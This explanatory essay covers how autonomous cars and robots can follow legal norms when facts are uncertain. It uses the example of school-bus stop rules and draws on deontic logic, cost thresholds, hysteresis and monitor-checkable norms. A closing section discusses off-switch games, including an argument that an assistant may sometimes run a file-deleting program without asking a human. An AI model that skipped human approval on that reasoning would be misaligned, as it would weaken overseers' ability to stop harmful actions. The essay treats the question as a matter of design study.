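A single incident can have more than one of these causes. In July 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a fault in the ranking and the second a fault in the grounding, so if both were present, correcting one would leave the other in place. Rivers reports that Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes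 between October 1 and November 9.

In the robot study, giving the social agent perfect perception closed 28.3 of the 35.3 points between it and full compliance. Waldner and colleagues attribute the remaining 7 points to the limits of the simulated environment, not to the logic. This result is encouraging for defeasible deontic logic, but the study used about a dozen rules on a nine-cell grid, where a wrong ranking would be easy to spot. In Waymo's much larger system, the wrong priority had no visible effect around school buses until engineers changed a different part of the software.

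## How should an agent act when it is unsure which rule applies?

When a truck hides a school bus's lights, an approaching self-driving car has to act before the view clears. Its designers first have to choose whether the car's duty depends on the actual signal or on the software's estimate of it. Section 545.066 bases the duty on the actual signal, since it requires a driver to stop if the signal is on and doesn't mention what the driver knew. But the software can act only on its estimate, so a rule meant to guide the car needs a condition that the software can check.

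### Norms about beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, present a logic whose norms can have conditions about beliefs, which input/output logic handles poorly. ("Doxastic" means relating to belief.) B(p) means that the agent believes p, and B̂(p) means that it considers p possible, or in other words does not believe that p is false. A programmer could then give the bus rule any of three activation conditions. If the car has no belief either way about the hidden lights, the results are:

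| Activation condition | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| *signal* | Duty to stop | No duty |
| B(*signal*) | No duty | No duty |
| B̂(*signal*) | Duty to stop | Duty to stop |

The condition *signal* gives the right duty in both cases, but the car can't tell which case it is in. With B(*signal*), a car with a dirty camera has fewer duties than a car with a clean one. With B̂(*signal*), a car in doubt has to stop in both cases.

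Doubt is harder to handle when caution also breaks a norm. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, and the car has a duty to move right, with a weight of 1. If there is a cyclist on its right, it also has a duty not to move right, with a weight of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist. The total weight of the violated norms is:

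| Decision | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

*Objective optimization* picks the decision with the lowest total in the actual situation, so the car should move right if there is no cyclist and stay if there is one. *Subjective optimization* picks the decision with the lowest worst-case total, given the car's beliefs. Moving right could bring the total to 2 and staying brings it to 1, so the car stays, which is the wrong choice by the objective measure if there is no cyclist.

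Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because the possible situations may not be equally likely, so a plain average could be unjustified. But if the software can estimate the probability p of a cyclist, it can use a weighted average instead. Moving right then has an expected penalty of 2p and staying has a penalty of 1, so moving right is better whenever p is below one half. A car that considers only the worst case would delay an ambulance even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a thousand.

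### When belief and fact agree

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two kinds of optimization agree if the problem is *local* and *truthful* (and every available decision is consistent with the facts and the norms). A problem is local if the agent's beliefs and decisions settle which norms exist, whether their conditions hold and whether it complies. It is truthful if every belief the agent holds about matters outside its control is correct, although it may have no belief about some of them. To make the example local, they rewrite the norms:

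- Move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and have ruled out a cyclist.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

A car that is unsure whether there is a cyclist can now stay where it is without violating a norm in either case. The two norms can never apply at the same time, so neither needs priority over the other.

A program can solve local problems by translating them into *weighted partial MaxSAT*, a standard optimization problem with some compulsory constraints and some optional ones, each of which has a cost if broken:

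1. Replace every condition about beliefs with true or false, according to what the car believes now.
2. For each norm, add a variable that is true exactly when the car violates the norm. This is a compulsory constraint.
3. Add an optional constraint that this variable is false, with the norm's weight as its cost.
4. Let a solver find the decision that breaks the least weight of optional constraints.

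In the rewritten example, the car can't violate the duty to move right, because that duty's condition is false. It violates the ban exactly when it moves right, so the solver returns "stay", with a penalty of 0. The translation takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting problem can take much longer. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented it.

The two measures agree partly because of how violations are counted. If there was no cyclist, the ambulance loses as much time as before, but the car no longer violates any norm by delaying it. If the car is wrongly certain that there is no cyclist, the rewritten norms require it to move right. It then violates neither norm when it hits the cyclist, even by the objective count, because the norms' conditions depend only on its beliefs. Designers should therefore have the car plan with norms about its beliefs, but judge it afterwards by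 norms about the facts.

This logic helps with uncertain facts, and its weights can settle conflicts between norms. It doesn't represent time, so it doesn't help with late notice or with a rule that changes during an action. It also doesn't represent degrees of belief. Camera data can almost never rule out a signal completely, so a car that applied B̂(*signal*) literally would stop for nearly every bus. The designers have to decide how small a probability counts as ruled out.

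### How sure is sure enough?

That probability depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the signal is on. Stopping needlessly costs a, and passing a signalling bus costs b. The expected cost of stopping is then (1 − p)a, and the expected cost of passing is pb. Stopping is cheaper when

pb > (1 − p)a, which is the same as p > a/(a + b)

If a is 1 and b is 99, the threshold is 1%, so the car should stop even for a bus whose lights are very probably off. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold and gives a similar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

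The formula assigns no cost to a correct stop. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, and criticizes a well-known data set on loans for ignoring this. In that data set, refusing a loan costs 1 if the applicant would have repaid it and 0 otherwise, although the bank keeps the same money either way. Stopping for a bus likewise delays the passenger whether or not the lights are flashing. If every stop costs a, the car should stop when p > a/b. With costs of 1 and 99, the threshold barely changes. But if a is larger than b, the threshold is above 100%, and the car drives past a bus even when it is certain that the lights are flashing.

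No statute says what a and b are, so in practice the manufacturer chooses them. A company could use the Texas fine of $500 to $1,250 as b. If it valued a passenger's missed flight at $2,000, its cars would pass the school bus and the company would pay the fine. But the legislature prohibited passing the bus, even for those willing to pay. Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights have the same weakness, because they also let an agent violate a duty whenever it values something else enough.

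Designers can limit this problem by weighing consequences only when they set the threshold for treating *signal* as true. Once p exceeds that threshold, the duty applies, and an enforcement gate can block the car from passing however late the passenger is. The manufacturer still chooses the threshold, so regulators should at least know what it is.

The threshold also works only if the probabilities are accurate. Elkan notes that one simple and common type of classifier tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, even when it ranks cases correctly. A detector with this flaw might report 0.1% when the true probability is 5%, and the car would drive on.

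Even an accurate detector needs correcting when it works under different conditions from those it was trained in. Suppose engineers trained it on equal numbers of buses with their signals on and off, and it gives one blurry image a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying these odds by the odds that a stopped bus in that place is signalling:

- At midday, if 2% of stopped buses are signalling, the odds are 1 to 49 and the corrected probability is about 0.9%.
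- Outside a school at 8 a.m., if 20% are signalling, the odds are 1 to 4 and the corrected probability is about 10%.

With a threshold of 1%, the car should drive on at midday and stop in the morning, although the image is the same.

A cost threshold works well when the facts are uncertain. It also helps when two cameras disagree, if the designers know how often each one is wrong and can combine the two reports into one probability. It is much less useful for vague conditions, where the probability could at best be an estimate of how a court would rule.

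### Two thresholds instead of one

When p hovers around a single threshold, the duty keeps switching on and off. Suppose both mistakes cost the same, so the threshold is 0.5, and the software makes eight estimates in a row:

| Estimate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | off |
| On at 0.5, off at 0.15 | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |

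With one threshold, the duty switches six times, and the car could repeatedly edge forward and brake next to the children. With separate thresholds for switching on and off, the duty switches twice. Control engineers call very fast switching *chattering*. Lecture slides from TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* list two remedies: *hysteresis*, which includes using two thresholds, and a minimum *dwell time*, which keeps each new setting in place for a fixed period.

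A dwell time can make the car ignore strong evidence for a duty if it applies when the duty is off as well as when it is on. With a threshold of 0.5 and a minimum of three estimates, the duty switches on at 0.6 and off at 0.48. It then has to stay off for three estimates, so the car ignores the 0.7 that follows, the strongest evidence in the series. Setting a minimum time for the duty but none for its absence would be safer.

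*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) discusses a similar problem in automatic control, where a supervisor program switches between several controllers. Switching too fast can make a system unstable even if it would be stable under each controller alone. A fixed dwell time, which is a minimum time between switches, limits the speed, but in some systems it can keep the wrong controller in place until the system runs out of control. The paper shows that for many systems it is enough to limit the average rate of switching. The number of switches in any period of length T must be at most N + T/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N allows for occasional bursts. A car with such a limit could react to the 0.7 at once if it had not used up its allowed switches. The theorems concern the stability of physical systems, so they suggest a design for norms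 but don't prove that it is safe.

Hysteresis can keep a duty in force too long. When the probability that the signal was on was 0.45, 0.48 and 0.4, the signal was more likely off, but the car kept waiting. This usually does little harm when a car is behind a school bus, but the same design is dangerous for permissions. A construction robot that treats its permit as valid until it is almost certain that the city has revoked it will keep entering the site. An agent should therefore stop relying on a permission after even weak evidence that it has lapsed, and require strong evidence before relying on it again.

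The thresholds should still reflect how harmful each mistake is. If wrongly ignoring the rule is 99 times as harmful as wrongly following it, releasing the car from the rule at a probability of 15% would be far too early. A designer might instead switch the rule on at 1% and off at 0.3%. Hysteresis helps when the evidence about a fact is unsteady. It doesn't help with vague conditions, and it makes an agent even later to notice that a duty has ended.

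### Norms that a monitor can check

Police, regulators and institutions also have to judge behavior they can only partly observe. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) proposes replacing a norm with the closest one that the monitor can check. In its example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 miles per hour, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70, so the approximate norm bans speeds above 70. Enforcing it catches drivers at 80 and misses drivers at 70, but doesn't penalize anyone who obeys the limit.

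In general, the method replaces each part of a norm with a version that the monitor can observe. A narrow version is true only when the original is certainly true, and a wide version is true whenever the original might be:

| Part of the norm | Prohibition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation condition | Narrow | Narrow |
| The act that the norm forbids or requires | Narrow | Wide |
| Deadline or termination condition | Wide | Narrow |

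Alechina and colleagues prove that anyone who violates the new norm has also violated the original, and that using any other norm with this guarantee would not detect more violations. Finding the new norm can take exponential time, and they show that the problem is computationally hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

Suppose a roadside camera can see a school bus's stop arm but not its lights. The approximate norm forbids passing while the arm is out, so it misses drivers who pass after the arm folds in but before the lights go off. If the camera also can't see the bus driver's hand, the bus driver might have waved cars past at any moment. The wide version of the termination condition is then always true, and nobody can violate the approximate norm. A school district that uses such videos to fine drivers must also film the bus driver, or accept a few wrong fines and let people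 contest them.

An agent deciding what to do needs the opposite kind of approximation, one that forbids more than the original norm. The safety margin in the robot-arm study did this by treating the cube as larger than it was.

When facts are hidden, norm approximation helps mainly by protecting people from false accusations. It doesn't settle conflicts or help someone caught by a change partway through an act. It is also less suitable when the monitor's operator can't change the norm, as with a statute. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) explores the alternative of keeping the norm and reconstructing the actions the monitor missed.

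### Time to comply

More certainty won't solve the problem when a car is already beside a bus as the lights come on. Legislators deal with similar problems through *transitional provisions*, which are rules for people caught between an old legal position and a new one. One example is section 11(1) of the British Nationality Act, which made certain people citizens on the day the act took effect.

A programmer could write that the duty to stop applies only to cars that are far enough away to stop when the signal comes on. At 35 miles per hour, a car that reacts in one second and then slows by 10 feet per second every second needs about 183 feet to stop. If it brakes twice as hard, it needs about 117 feet. The programmer therefore has to decide the hardest braking the rule requires, and what a car too close to stop that way must do instead, such as slow down and watch for children.

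For a robot whose permit ends while it is lawfully on a building site, a programmer could write an achievement obligation to leave within ten minutes, much like the two extra steps suggested for the robot arm. In Alechina and colleagues' system, once an obligation is in force, it stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if the activation condition is no longer true. The obligation to leave must persist in this way because the permit ends in a single instant. The programmer must also add a temporary permission that outranks the ban on being on the site, because otherwise the robot would violate the ban while leaving.

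Transitional provisions are the natural remedy for rules that change during an action. They also help with late notice if the grace period is longer than the usual delay. They don't help an agent that is unsure whether anything has changed, and they give it one more fact to establish, which is whether the robot entered lawfully. The grace period must fit the reason for the change. If the city revoked the permit because a wall was about to collapse, a ten-minute grace period would be too long.

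### Asking a human

An agent in doubt can also ask a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives an argument for doing so. In its model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or stop the action. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good and a rational human knows, waiting is the best choice, because the human will stop only the bad actions.

The human may know less than the agent, however. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with a software assistant that has a program for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the program is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0. Running it is worth:

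| Computer | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can base the decision only on the version. On version 1.0, running an unknown program is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the human agrees. The overall average is 1. If the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. So always asking is not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational human who has the same goals.

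But the assistant could do even better by telling the human which program it has. The human would then approve only the two matching combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Without such communication, the effects of information are hard to predict. In some of their examples, the best policy has the assistant ask less often after the human becomes better informed.

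A car should also treat a remote worker's answer as evidence, not as fact. Suppose the car is 95% sure that a bus is signalling, and the worker is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the bus is signalling. If the worker answers "No" and the two make mistakes independently, the probability that the bus is signalling falls to 50%. If the car may drive on only when that probability is below 1%, it should stay where it is. A "No" would justify driving on only if the worker were wrong less than once in about 1,900 answers. In the Austin incident that the NTSB is investigating, the car drove past the bus after a single mistaken "No".

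Garber and colleagues assume that asking a human carries no penalty, but a car usually has to stop to wait for an answer, and remote workers can fall behind when many cars ask at once. Asking therefore helps little when notice comes late or a rule switches during an action. It helps with uncertain facts and conflicting signals if the human has a better view or learns what the car has seen.

A human can also help with vague conditions. For example, a remote worker can decide that a bus has waited long enough for a late child. But the worker has no authority to settle what the statute means, and another worker might decide differently the next day. If the company records these decisions, it can turn the recurring ones into a written rule that regulators and courts can examine.
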